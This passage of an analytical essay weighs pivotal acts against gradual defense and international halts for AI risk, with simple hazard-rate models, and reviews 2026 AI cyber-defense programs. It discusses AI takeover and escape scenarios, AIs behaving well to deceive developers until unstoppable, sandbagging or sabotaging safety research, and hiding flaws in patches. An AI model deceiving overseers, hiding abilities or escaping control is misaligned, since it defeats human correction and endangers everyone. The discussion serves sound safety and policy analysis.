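Both men could be right about the order of events. Small failures, such as the Hugging Face break-in, are already happening. They disagree about how much people can learn about large failures from small ones. A cracked wing on a small aircraft is good evidence about larger wings, but an AI, unlike metal, might behave differently when it has a chance to escape. Yudkowsky expects some problems to appear only in very capable systems, such as an AI deliberately behaving well to deceive its programmers. He reasons that if this problem appears at a typical point in AI development, about half of superintelligence's alignment problems will first appear after it, when the AI may already be hiding them.

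In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, points out that drinking from a new bottle of water is also a critical try, since a drinker killed by poison in the water can't learn from the mistake. Nobody worries, because poison is very unlikely. People also sometimes get complicated things right the first time by practicing where less is at stake, as they did before the moon landing. Carlsmith thinks the main worry about AI is that such practice might not teach people enough. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, he calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes" and considers it the most fundamental one in controlling an AI's motivations.

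Drexler partly concedes the point about speed. He says that if existing computers are powerful enough to run broadly superhuman AI as soon as somebody writes the software, the potential for swift change will be unprecedented. He still thinks informed caution could prevent surprises. But his examples come from technologies whose developers had years between a small failure and a large one, and AI developers might have weeks.

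### Critical tries inside a gradual program

A gradual program can also contain critical tries. *On first critical tries in AI alignment* ties them to the moment when AI systems gain a decisive strategic advantage over humanity, which here means that they could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. Carlsmith distinguishes four ways this could happen:

| Who could defeat humanity | How defenses could help |
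|---|---|
| One AI agent acting alone | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single agent |
| Several agents that coordinate | Rely less on agents for defense, and keep them from coordinating |
| Several agents that seek power at about the same time without coordinating | Hard to prevent, because cutting off communication isn't enough |
| Several agents that seek power over a longer period | Notice and contain each attempt before the next one |

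Drexler's defenses are meant to prevent the first case, and Carlsmith thinks preventing it is both plausible and worth working toward. But if only other superintelligent agents can guard computers against a superintelligent hacker, the hacker and the guards together might be able to defeat humanity. Carlsmith suggests that AI systems that aren't agents and ordinary tools whose properties people can verify could do some of the guarding. This supports Drexler's preference for bounded services, although Carlsmith still finds it worryingly hard to see how people would avoid depending on agents.

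The last two cases differ mainly in how much time people have to correct each failure. Suppose it takes two months to contain an AI that has escaped from its developers. If a second one escapes six months later, people can deal with the two separately, but if it escapes three days later, they have to fight both at once. A war, a natural disaster, or the sight of one AI rebelling successfully could give many AI systems a reason to act at the same time.

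People might not know when a critical try was taking place. For example, a country might hand its power grid, border checks and air defenses to AI services over ten years, while keeping the old crews as backup. In the early years a fault would do damage, but the crews could take over. Suppose the government dismissed the last crews in the eighth year to save money. The decision would look like an ordinary budget cut, but from that day the country would rely completely on its AI defenses, and a hidden flaw in them could be fatal.

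The country could keep some steps correctable by paying the crews to stay and having them run the grid without AI for a few days each year. This would help less as attacks became too fast for human crews to handle. A program might then have several steps that must work on the first try, while a pivotal act has one. If five steps each had an independent 2 percent chance of a fatal flaw, the total risk would be nearly 10 percent.

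### A simple model of the two routes

A small model with illustrative numbers can show what the choice depends on. It uses the hazard rate, which is the chance per year of an irrecoverable catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. If the hazard rate adds up to *H* over a period, the chance of a catastrophe during that period is 1 − exp(−*H*), where exp(−*H*) is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power −*H*.

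Suppose the hazard rate starts at 10 percent a year, and gradual defense makes it decay at a rate of 0.5 a year. After *t* years it is 0.1 × exp(−0.5*t*), which comes to about 6 percent after one year and 0.8 percent after five. Over all future years it adds up to 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2, so the total risk is

1 − exp(−0.2) ≈ 18 percent.

Now suppose people prepare a pivotal act for one year instead. They build no other defenses, so the hazard rate stays at 10 percent until they act. The act fails fatally with probability *q* and otherwise ends all risk forever. The chance of surviving both the year and the act is exp(−0.1) × (1 − *q*). This equals the chance of surviving with gradual defense when

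*q* = 1 − exp(−0.1) ≈ 9.5 percent.

The act is the better choice only if *q* is lower than this. The comparison also depends heavily on preparation time. If the act took two years to prepare, the hazard would add up to 0.2 before it happened, and even a perfectly safe act would only match gradual defense.

The result changes if the defenses never become perfect. Suppose gradual defense leaves an additional risk of 0.5 percent a year that nobody can remove, perhaps because new technology keeps creating new ways to attack. Over a century this adds 0.5 to the total hazard, more than the 0.2 from the much higher annual risk that people soon bring under control. The total hazard becomes 0.7, and the risk over the century rises to about 50 percent. An act that removed all danger for the whole century would then be better at any *q* below 1 − exp(−0.6), or about 45 percent.

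Yudkowsky would probably reject the assumption that the hazard rate falls, since he expects weaker and weaker actors to become able to destroy the world. If the rate stayed at 10 percent, the risk over 20 years would be 86 percent, and a pivotal act after one year would be better at any *q* below 85 percent. This helps explain why he would accept an AGI with almost even odds of killing more than a billion people.

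The first version of the model also favors gradual defense because it leaves out any critical tries that gradual defense might involve. If the program had five, each with a 2 percent chance of failure, the break-even *q* would rise from 9.5 to about 18 percent.

### How long an act's effect lasts

So far the act has ended the danger permanently, or at least for a century. Many imagined acts, such as destroying the world's GPUs once, would only interrupt it. Suppose the act removes all danger for a limited time, and people use that time to build defenses as quickly as they would have under the gradual program. With no permanent risk left over, the highest *q* at which the act is worthwhile depends on the length of the interruption:

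| How long the act removes all danger | Break-even *q* |
|---|---|
| 1 year | None: gradual defense is better even if the act is perfectly safe |
| 2 years | 2.6 percent |
| 5 years | 8.0 percent |
| 10 years | 9.4 percent |
| Forever | 9.5 percent |

A pivotal act that prevents the danger for ten years is almost as good as one that prevents it forever, if people use the ten years well. If they build nothing in that time and start the gradual program only when the danger returns, the total risk is 26 percent even if the act itself is perfectly safe, compared with 18 percent if they start the gradual program immediately.

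If gradual defense leaves a permanent risk of 0.5 percent a year, a ten-year interruption is much less valuable than a permanent one. The break-even *q* for the century falls from about 45 percent to about 14 percent, because the risk returns for the remaining 89 years. An act would have to provide lasting protection to justify the 45 percent figure.

One critic argues that even shutting down every competing AI project might not give people much more time, because those inside the project that did it could still feel pressure to hurry. In the critic's thought experiment, the UN Security Council authorizes an AI that permanently stops all rivals and then lets a worldwide electorate choose the goals of a more powerful successor. The electorate has to decide quickly, and one proposed set of goals has an unnoticed flaw. If that proposal wins, the successor gives people long and happy lives while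 gently persuading them that a smaller population is better. Humanity then dies out over a few dozen generations without anyone objecting.

The critic still considers the first AI's intervention pivotal, since almost everyone would otherwise have died soon. The imagined extinction is extremely gradual, but nobody corrects the error because nobody recognizes it. The story shows that the project has to be able to wait after it has stopped its rivals, and MIRI's plan for a stable period depends on this too. It doesn't show that pressure to hurry is inevitable, since Yudkowsky's fifty uploaded researchers would have plenty of time to think.

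### Moving through a minefield

In *Racing through a minefield* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy before joining Anthropic, compares AI development to a race through a minefield. Every racer wants to be ahead, but anyone who moves too fast may step on a mine, and a single mine is enough to endanger them all. A racer who moves too slowly may leave the lead to somebody less careful.

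Suppose a careful company's AI has a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if the company deploys it now, and a year of safety work would reduce this to 20 percent. There is also a 5 percent chance that a careless rival causes a catastrophe during that year. Deploying now gives a 70 percent chance of survival, while waiting gives 0.95 × 0.8 = 76 percent, so the company should wait. If the same year's work would only reduce the risk from 10 percent to 8 percent, waiting would lower the chance of survival from 90 percent to about 87 percent. (These numbers are invented, and they assume that deploying the AI successfully ends the danger from rivals.)

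Karnofsky hopes that careful actors will always have enough combined power to stop careless ones from deploying dangerous AI, or to stop that AI from causing a catastrophe. He doesn't look for one decisive moment to act. One of his methods, "defensive deployment", is close to Drexler's proposal. Careful developers would wait to release powerful systems until a catastrophe was unlikely, then release them urgently. These systems could find and repair security holes, monitor dangerous projects and do more safety research. Competition from these systems would also make it harder for a misaligned AI to earn money or find allies.

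This gives careful developers a reason to keep building AI, since they would otherwise fall behind the people they need to contain. It also makes them rely on their own judgment of when a system is safe enough. Karnofsky calls one difficulty in judging this the King Lear problem, after Shakespeare's king, who learns how his daughters really feel about him only after giving them his kingdom. It is hard to predict how someone will behave with power over you from how they behaved without it. Training an AI not to act dangerously might only teach it to wait until nobody can stop it. The company in the example could then believe it had reduced its risk to 20 percent when the risk was still 30 percent.

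In a podcast interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky put the odds of things going well in the race at roughly 50/50 even if people stayed reckless, though he thought they were taking far more risk than they should.

### Using AI to make the next AI safer

Careful developers would have a better chance in this race if AI did much of the safety work. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) proposes aiming first for an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that could safely do every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. It would not have to be a superintelligence. Developers would use it to work out how to make more capable systems safe before building them.

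Carlsmith argues that this route is at least as likely to succeed as having humans do all the research. If people could work out how to build an aligned superintelligence by themselves, they could also build a less capable aligned AI researcher, and they might manage that even if they couldn't build the superintelligence. The AI researcher could work much faster than they could. In the company example, a year of work might reduce the risk from 30 percent to 5 percent instead of 20 percent, without giving careless rivals any more time.

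Carlsmith would start with research that people can check by experiment or mathematical proof, then use the results to develop better ways of judging more conceptual work. A misaligned AI might still sabotage its research or pretend to be less capable than it is. People also have few examples of good alignment research to train an AI on, and they may not devote enough computing power or staff to such research. Carlsmith considers these practical problems extremely serious and says he has no fancy answers to them.

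Carlsmith also distinguishes having an automated researcher from what he calls "hand-off", when humans no longer play a meaningful part in making the research safe or good. Before hand-off, people can review the work and stop it if they find a problem, but afterward they may have no independent way to notice an error. A program that had been correctable could then reach another critical try. He doesn't think automation requires hand-off, and suggests that humans could review research while it continued and intervene only when something looked wrong.

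Even very fast researchers need some time before the next, more dangerous system arrives. A leading company could slow down and use its lead to work on safety, but Carlsmith points out in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that it would have only as much time as its lead. At present that would usually be months. A longer slowdown would require other developers to slow down too. In Carlsmith's example of two rival countries, the risk of extinction is 50 percent if the first country rushes to build superintelligence, 60 percent if its rival gets there first, and 10 percent if neither rushes. The first country is better off rushing if it is sure its rival will, but it may be much better off waiting if its rival waits too.

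### When each route is better

Gradual defense is better when people can reduce the hazard quickly, keep their steps correctable and eventually make the remaining risk very small. A pivotal act is better when the hazard stays high, the act is ready soon and fairly safe, and its effects last long enough for people to build something permanent. If the act is almost certain to kill everyone and the hazard won't fall, there is little hope with either. Yudkowsky's view is close to this last case.

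Nobody can estimate most of these quantities well. The world has never had an unrecoverable AI catastrophe, so there is no data for calculating a hazard rate or how fast defenses would reduce it. Two researchers extended one of Karnofsky's scenarios, about a fictional AI company trying to avoid catastrophe, and put the company's chance of success at 25 percent and 56 percent respectively. A disagreement that large could easily reverse a choice that depends on whether *q* is above or below 9.5 percent.

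People could learn some of the numbers during a gradual program by measuring how often test attacks succeeded, how long they took to notice, and whether the backup crews could still run the power grid. These tests would miss attacks that nobody had thought of. Learning *q* would be much harder, because nobody can attempt a pivotal act a thousand times and count the failures. Yudkowsky points out that other people would notice even harmless failed attempts.

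People could also begin with gradual defense and keep a pivotal act in reserve. In the model without a permanent risk, an act available immediately would be worthwhile at any *q* below 18 percent. That limit would fall to 11 percent after a year of improving defenses and to 1.6 percent after five. With a permanent risk of 0.5 percent a year, counted over the rest of the century, the limit after five years would still be about 39 percent. The case for waiting would therefore depend heavily on whether the remaining risk was shrinking toward zero or had stopped falling, which might be hard to tell even after several quiet years.

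## Could many actors end the danger without a decisive AI step?

Yudkowsky expects that the first group with a sufficiently powerful AI will be the one able to carry out a pivotal act. Critch agrees that the world can't let careless AGI projects run forever. But he denies that the first group has to use its own AI to stop them, since governments can pass laws, inspect buildings and seize equipment without such an AI.

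### Showing outsiders what AI can do

Critch argues that before a company develops AGI, it will probably develop other surprising abilities. It can show them to neutral, influential outsiders who didn't believe such abilities were possible or worrying, and those people can help bring in regulation. He doesn't want to leave the job entirely to governments, since companies could offer advice and build some of the infrastructure. But no company would have to do all the work or make all the judgment calls.

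Suppose a company's AI finds a way to shut down a copy of a national power grid. The company shows this to ministers, who require a license for any AI with the same ability and send inspectors to the country's data centers. The AI only finds a software flaw, and officials take all the steps that stop other developers.

A commenter on Critch's post says that a plan with less technical ability needs more political ability, and vice versa. At the extremes, somebody who could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement wouldn't need political support, and a ruler of the whole world wouldn't need advanced technology. Neither extreme is plausible, so a real plan needs some of both. The commenter adds that a potentially dangerous AI should be no more powerful than its job requires, much as a phone app should have as few permissions as possible.

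Yudkowsky's argument assumes very little political ability, so it requires an AI powerful enough to overcome everyone who resists. If governments cooperated, a much weaker AI might be enough, or AI might not be needed at all. But the ministers in the example would also have to persuade other countries, and the company's rivals might be only months behind.

### Sharing the work among many institutions

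In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch imagines an "AI immune system". The whole internet becomes much more secure, and a network of devices can use an electromagnetic pulse (a burst of energy that damages electronics) to disable any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. Critch would call this a pivotal act if a single institution forced it on the world, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each did part of the work, such as designing the devices or installing them in their own territory.

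Many actors could give the world the same protection as one group taking a decisive AI step. Critch thinks their approach would be safer because it wouldn't change the whole world at once, and easier because it would alarm people less than one group acting alone. He says the coordination problems are very difficult, and he doesn't predict that humanity will solve them.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that vague proposals sound less frightening than they are. He asked who would run the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He said he chose burning all GPUs as his example to be frank about how scary such measures would be.

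Other commenters discussed whether anyone could build the detectors. One pointed out that engineers can already make a computer effectively impossible to hack if it runs fixed code on specialized hardware and accepts very little input. Another doubted that a detector of rogue AI could be so simple, because it would have to process large amounts of data from unsafe machines and receive frequent updates. The first commenter also thought the pulse would probably require an explosive warhead, so a false alarm might send a missile into China or Russia.

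Sharing control could reduce that danger. If each country operated only the devices on its own soil, a false alarm in one country wouldn't send a weapon into another. But a government that hosted the rogue AI, or didn't believe the warning, could then refuse to fire. A pivotal process may still need someone with the power to overrule such a government.

### Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, rejects the search for a single decisive act. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his June 2022 reply to Yudkowsky's list, he says aligned AI systems can reduce the danger by advancing alignment research, convincingly demonstrating the risk, and consuming the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might have used to grow explosively.

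Free energy here means opportunities that nobody has taken yet. A rogue AI might break into millions of badly protected computers, or earn a fortune by doing work that no other AI could do. If aligned systems have already secured the computers and offer the same work cheaply, the rogue AI has much less to gain. Taking these opportunities first is close to the defenses Drexler describes, and it works even against developers who ignore every warning.

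Christiano's measures could have a large effect together even if none were decisive. Suppose 20 groups each have an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and each measure halves part of the problem:

| Measures in place | Groups still building dangerous AI | Chance of catastrophe per group | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 10% | 88% |
| Better alignment research | 20 | 5% | 64% |
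| The same, plus demonstrations that persuade half the groups to stop | 10 | 5% | 40% |
| The same, plus defenses that contain half of the remaining failures | 10 | 2.5% | 22% |

With these invented numbers, the chance of survival rises from 12 percent to 78 percent, although no single measure adds more than 24 points.

Christiano expects impressive demonstrations before AI can overpower everyone. Developers constantly train their systems to do impressive things, so a system that hid its abilities would do badly in training. He also thinks AI will help with alignment research well before it is catastrophically dangerous. One critic of such arguments says gradual progress isn't enough, because the useful abilities have to arrive before the dangerous ones. If the dangerous ones come first, gradual progress may make things worse.

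Christiano also thinks Yudkowsky gives up on ordinary politics too quickly. Yudkowsky imagines a laboratory gaining overwhelming power and using it for a fairly limited policy, such as restricting powerful computers. Christiano says that preferring this route to traditional policy influence requires extreme confidence about the details of politics. Persuading governments to adopt the policy would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he thinks its probability is still much higher than the one Yudkowsky gives for humanity's survival overall.

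He is far from confident in governments himself. Stopping the development of powerful AI would require the kind of international coordination that has often failed, even when the stakes were clear and countries had much less to gain by cheating. In 2019 he gave humanity 50-50 odds of rising to the challenge of a new problem with very large stakes, and COVID-19 lowered his confidence. He also doesn't expect a strong consensus about the danger until AI already poses a meaningful risk of extinction each year. That makes both his hopes and Critch's harder to rely on, because even if the demonstrations exist, they might not convince enough people in time.

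The approach needs time to work. A secondhand comment in *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* reports that Christiano now gives only a 40 percent chance to a slow takeoff, in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. If so, he may now expect less time for many small measures to take effect.

### Why contributions may not add up to prevention

Yudkowsky had an answer to this kind of proposal before Christiano wrote. His guarded definition of a pivotal act, in Arbital's *Pivotal act*, excludes small additions to a "large pool of goodness", and he could say that one more alignment paper is such an addition.

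The last row of the table shows why he might remain worried. The 22 percent risk covers only ten groups. If more groups kept gaining the ability and the measures didn't improve, the risk would reach 72 percent after 50 groups had tried and 92 percent after 100. To prevent that rise, either the measures have to keep improving or somebody has to stop new groups from gaining the ability.

A commenter on Critch's second post complains that the concept of a pivotal act leads people to ignore changes such as getting 20 percent of AI developers a year to take safety seriously. That would be very valuable. But if it converted a fifth of the remaining careless developers each year, 11 percent of the original number would still be careless after ten years, and one of them might be enough to cause a catastrophe. The commenter would answer that small shifts can sometimes change everyone else's incentives.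 For example, once most developers accept inspections, insurers and chip suppliers might refuse to deal with the rest.

Another commenter distinguishes making a project safer from making the world safer. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, American regulators blocked some tests, which reduced the harm from bad tests but did much more harm by limiting testing. Sharing a project among many institutions might likewise make it less likely to cause a disaster, but slow it so much that a careless rival causes one first. The commenter is happy to consider pivotal processes, but doesn't want people to rule out single acts in advance in case humanity needs one.

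Demonstrations are the most likely of Christiano's measures to stop new groups completely, because they might persuade governments to do it. Alignment research helps only developers who use it, and defenses have to keep up with each new attacker.

### MIRI turns to governments

MIRI now puts more hope in governments than in a decisive AI. In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained that MIRI had until recently placed much more hope in using aligned AI to deal with the spread of AGI, because the difficulties of an international halt had seemed too obvious. By 2023 MIRI had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and had found the public and politicians more receptive than it expected. At a US Senate forum Bourgon attended, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, began by asking everyone for their probability of an AI doomsday.

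MIRI therefore made policy and communications its main priorities. It wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. If governments lacked the political will for a halt, they could at least build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later.

Bourgon wrote that such efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to succeed. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI likewise said it was more hopeful about international agreements only "relatively speaking". One colleague, Lisa Thiergart, disagreed with the new priorities. She expected more from technical research and from influencing decision makers at AI companies than from major regulation within one to three years.

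This is close to the comparison Christiano made in 2022. Someone who thinks an AI-powered pivotal act will almost certainly fail can prefer a treaty with only a small chance of success. MIRI had not concluded that pivotal acts were unnecessary, or that alignment was easier than Yudkowsky had claimed.

MIRI's later work also shows how far it has moved from its 2017 plan. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. One is a national project in which the United States races to build advanced AI and then takes control of AI development everywhere. This resembles the earlier plan for a leading project to end the danger with its technology, though a government would run it. Barnett and Scher rate its risks of losing control of AI, of war and of a harmful permanent political order as high. For an internationally coordinated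 halt, they rate the first two risks as low and the third as medium. (The ratings are their own judgments.)

They are also pessimistic about relying on defensive technology, because some weapons, especially biological ones, look much easier to make than to defend against. Drexler's proposal to monitor gene synthesis partly addresses this problem, but it would need worldwide inspection, just as a halt would.

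### How an international halt would work

MIRI's technical governance team wrote a full draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The team estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without making others do the same, the next closest actor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

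The main rule limits how many calculations developers may use to train a model:

| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Coalition must approve and monitor the training |
| More than 10²⁴ | Forbidden |

The upper limit is lower than the amount used to train some existing models. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times the limit to train its R1 model. But people could keep using existing AI systems.

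To enforce the limits, the coalition would find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and inspect how people used them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common AI chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performed 5 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second, a hidden group of 16 could pass the lower limit in about two weeks but would need four years to reach the upper one. To reach it sooner, a secret project would have to hide many more chips, which would make it easier to find.

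Better algorithms could undermine these limits. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a model trained at the upper limit three years from now would match one trained today with 27 times as many calculations. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that advances toward superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Inspectors would check compliance through methods such as interviews and whistleblowers. The research ban seems harder to enforce than the limits on chips, since a researcher can develop an idea without buying any equipment.

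The coalition could pressure countries outside the agreement with sanctions and visa bans, and disrupt their development of superintelligence if necessary. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would mean losing some benefits of AI and would create some risk of authoritarian rule, though they expect a greater risk without it. They believe it would work technically if countries adopted it immediately, but say the political will does not yet exist. Waiting could make monitoring impossible if chips or training methods change.

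### What a halt would do to the original argument

If a halt is feasible, inspectors and police could stop careless developers before anyone built a world-destroying AI. People could then survive without aligning such an AI, so Yudkowsky's final conclusion would fail.

A halt would not affect his claim that there are no weak pivotal acts, because governments could carry it out without any AI. Critics of the claim would still have to find an act that a harmless AI would make possible.

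The halt could itself be pivotal under Yudkowsky's definition if it lasted long enough and people used the time well. Barnett and Scher say one drawback is that it is "not a complete strategy", and they think the necessary research might take decades. Bourgon reports that Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares would use the time to make humans more intelligent, perhaps by uploading them, and leave alignment to those smarter people. That plan would return to one of Yudkowsky's original pivotal acts, but researchers might be able to do it slowly and without a dangerous AI.

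A halt that strictly limited training could hinder Drexler's plan by preventing superintelligent-level services as well as superintelligent agents, leaving the defenders with roughly the AI they already have. Governments could allow an exception for defensive services, but this would be safe only if Drexler is right that such services can stay bounded. Otherwise the defenses would have to wait until alignment research made more progress.

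### Whether warnings are moving governments

Events in 2026 partly tested Critch's hope that evidence of danger would bring in outsiders. The Hugging Face break-in was a more convincing demonstration than a laboratory exercise, because the agents attacked a real company. Employees of AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay for slowing development. The White House and leading AI companies agreed to a voluntary accord, and the United States and China agreed to talks on AI.

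This is more political movement than we would expect if demonstrations had no effect. The employees and Amodei also show that some of the people Yudkowsky expects to resist a slowdown would support one. But it is hard to tell how much the incidents contributed. Companies may prefer a voluntary accord to a law, and two military rivals have good reasons to discuss AI even if neither fears extinction.

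Neither the accord nor the talks amount to a halt. A company can abandon a voluntary promise when a competitor pulls ahead, and an agreement to talk does not limit anyone's training. The world still lacks the draft treaty's binding limits, reliable record of where the chips are, inspectors with a right to enter, and agreed response to countries that refuse. So Christiano's worry that governments would respond unproductively remains plausible.

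Governments would also have to act quickly. If negotiators took three years to agree on inspections, developers now months behind the leaders would have plenty of time to catch up, unless everyone slowed down in the meantime. The commenter who described the trade-off between technical and political ability says that a shock won't make politicians smarter but may change their priorities. Regulators could have approved COVID-19 vaccines faster if somebody had built the factories, designed the emergency trials and met with them beforehand. Preparing an off switch would help in the same way. If inspectors already knew where the chips were when a worse incident happened, governments could order a halt within days. If they had to find the chips first, the search might take longer than the leaders' advantage would last.

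## Cyber defense as a small-scale test

While governments were still discussing what to agree on, AI companies tried a small version of Drexler's plan. One of his four steps is to put defenses in place before the attacker arrives. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both had models that were unusually good at hacking, and they reserved the strongest hacking abilities for people who protect software. The trial was only partial, because human hackers had already been attacking computers for decades. The companies hoped to help people repair the most important software before a new threat appeared, an attacker with an equally strong AI.

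### Who got early access

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but didn't release it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an attacker misuse a program. Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised them up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

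On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of the company's partners could affect more than 100 million people. A week later, Anthropic released its next model as Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted defenders. Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model* describes Mythos 5 as the same underlying model with key safeguards removed.

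In August, Anthropic began offering something closer to an AI service in Drexler's sense. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their own code, but they receive only a list of flaws and suggested patches (small changes that repair them). They can't ask the model to write an attack, and a person has to approve every patch. These restrictions limit what a malicious customer could do with the model, but give less protection against a misaligned model, which could hide a new flaw in a patch that the reviewer might miss.

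OpenAI runs a similar program called Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (August 10, 2026) announced two levels of access for approved defenders. Daybreak Blue covers work such as reviewing code, analyzing malicious software and checking patches (TechRadar, *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*). Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialized model that can also find unknown flaws and develop attacks that use them (Engadget, *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*). OpenAI also committed $1 billion in subsidized access over six months for defenders such as local governments, community banks and nonprofits.

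Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) notes that OpenAI expanded defenders' access just days after delaying GPT-6 Astra, its next main model, because of Astra's hacking abilities. When OpenAI began releasing Astra in September, the public version refused advanced hacking requests, and the company said only a small group of testers would get the full abilities. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that both companies now help decide which defenders can use the best tools.

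### What the defenders found and repaired

Mythos Preview quickly found flaws that people had missed for years. One in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to the machine. OpenBSD's developers have fixed the flaw. In a progress report on May 22, Anthropic wrote that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

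The totals soon became much larger. Anthropic's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. More than 33,000 of the flaws that they and Anthropic found were rated high or critical in severity. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports just over 9,300 patches, or about seven for every 100 flaws, though one patch may repair several. The partners' figures come from only 33 organizations, and Anthropic thinks the true number of flaws is at least five times higher.

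These are mostly Anthropic's own figures, but there is some independent evidence of a surge. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 major software organizations disclosed each month. The June count was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly count before Anthropic's announcement. Epoch cautions that people may also have been looking harder.

AI has made flaws much easier to find, and there are now too few people to confirm and repair them. Volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse, and some have asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Companies repairing their own code have moved faster. In three weeks, Anthropic's customers used another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

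### The same skills help attackers

An AI that can find a flaw may also be able to exploit it. Anthropic tested this with 50 flaws that people had already discovered in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. Each model got five attempts at each flaw, starting from a known crash. Mythos Preview produced a working attack in 181 of 250 attempts, or 72 percent. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier, succeeded in two. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) cautions that the test removed several of Firefox's protections and that nobody has independently repeated it.

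The UK's AISI tests whether models can carry out longer attacks. It uses cyber ranges, which simulate multi-step attacks such as the 32-step one described earlier. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's ranges from start to finish.

A test on a simulated network can't show how often the same attack would succeed against a company whose staff were actively defending its network. But AISI estimates that leading open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to seven months. This gives a rough idea of how long defenders have between the first model with a new hacking skill and the first one that anybody can download.

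### Can repairs keep ahead of imitators?

Suppose, for illustration, that defenders know about every flaw at the start and repair half of the remaining ones every two months. After *t* months, the share left is 0.5^(*t*/2). If attackers are four months behind, 25 percent of the flaws are still open when they find them. If they are seven months behind, about 9 percent are still open.

Repairs to open-source software have been much slower than this. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 97. By November 2, it had reported 5,087, of which 629 were patched (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic sent new reports faster than maintainers could deal with them, so the number of reported flaws still open rose from 1,499 to 4,458.

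Maintainers patched 532 flaws in about 5.4 months, or about 99 a month, while the number of open reports averaged roughly 3,000. They were therefore repairing about 3.3 percent of the open flaws each month. At that rate, repairing half of any batch would take about 21 months.

| Attackers' lag | Flaws left if defenders repair half every two months | Flaws left at the open-source rate |
|---|---|---|
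| 4 months | 25% | 88% |
| 5 months | 18% | 85% |
| 7 months | 9% | 79% |

The last column probably makes the situation look somewhat worse than it is. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so some of the "open" flaws may not be real. It may also miss some repairs, and maintainers have good reason to leave trivial flaws until later. In May, Anthropic wrote that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but by then people had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported. The average may describe the ones that people had already finished. (The totals themselves have also changed. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company removed many duplicate reports from the November count.)

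A patch doesn't protect users until they install it. Once developers publish a patch, attackers can study it to learn what was wrong with the old version, which many people may still be running.

The actual lag was toward the short end of the range. In early June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. But by its own researchers' account, Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.3 had similar skills after only five months. In those months, defenders had fixed a lot of important software, but most known flaws in open-source projects remained.

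Defenders also don't know about every flaw at the start. If 1,000 flaws are open, and every two months defenders repair half of them while new code and better AI reveal another 200, the number open falls to 700 after two months and 550 after four. It eventually settles at 400, where defenders repair 200 flaws and discover 200 more in each period. To get lower, they have to repair flaws faster or write software with fewer of them.

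### Doubts about the figures

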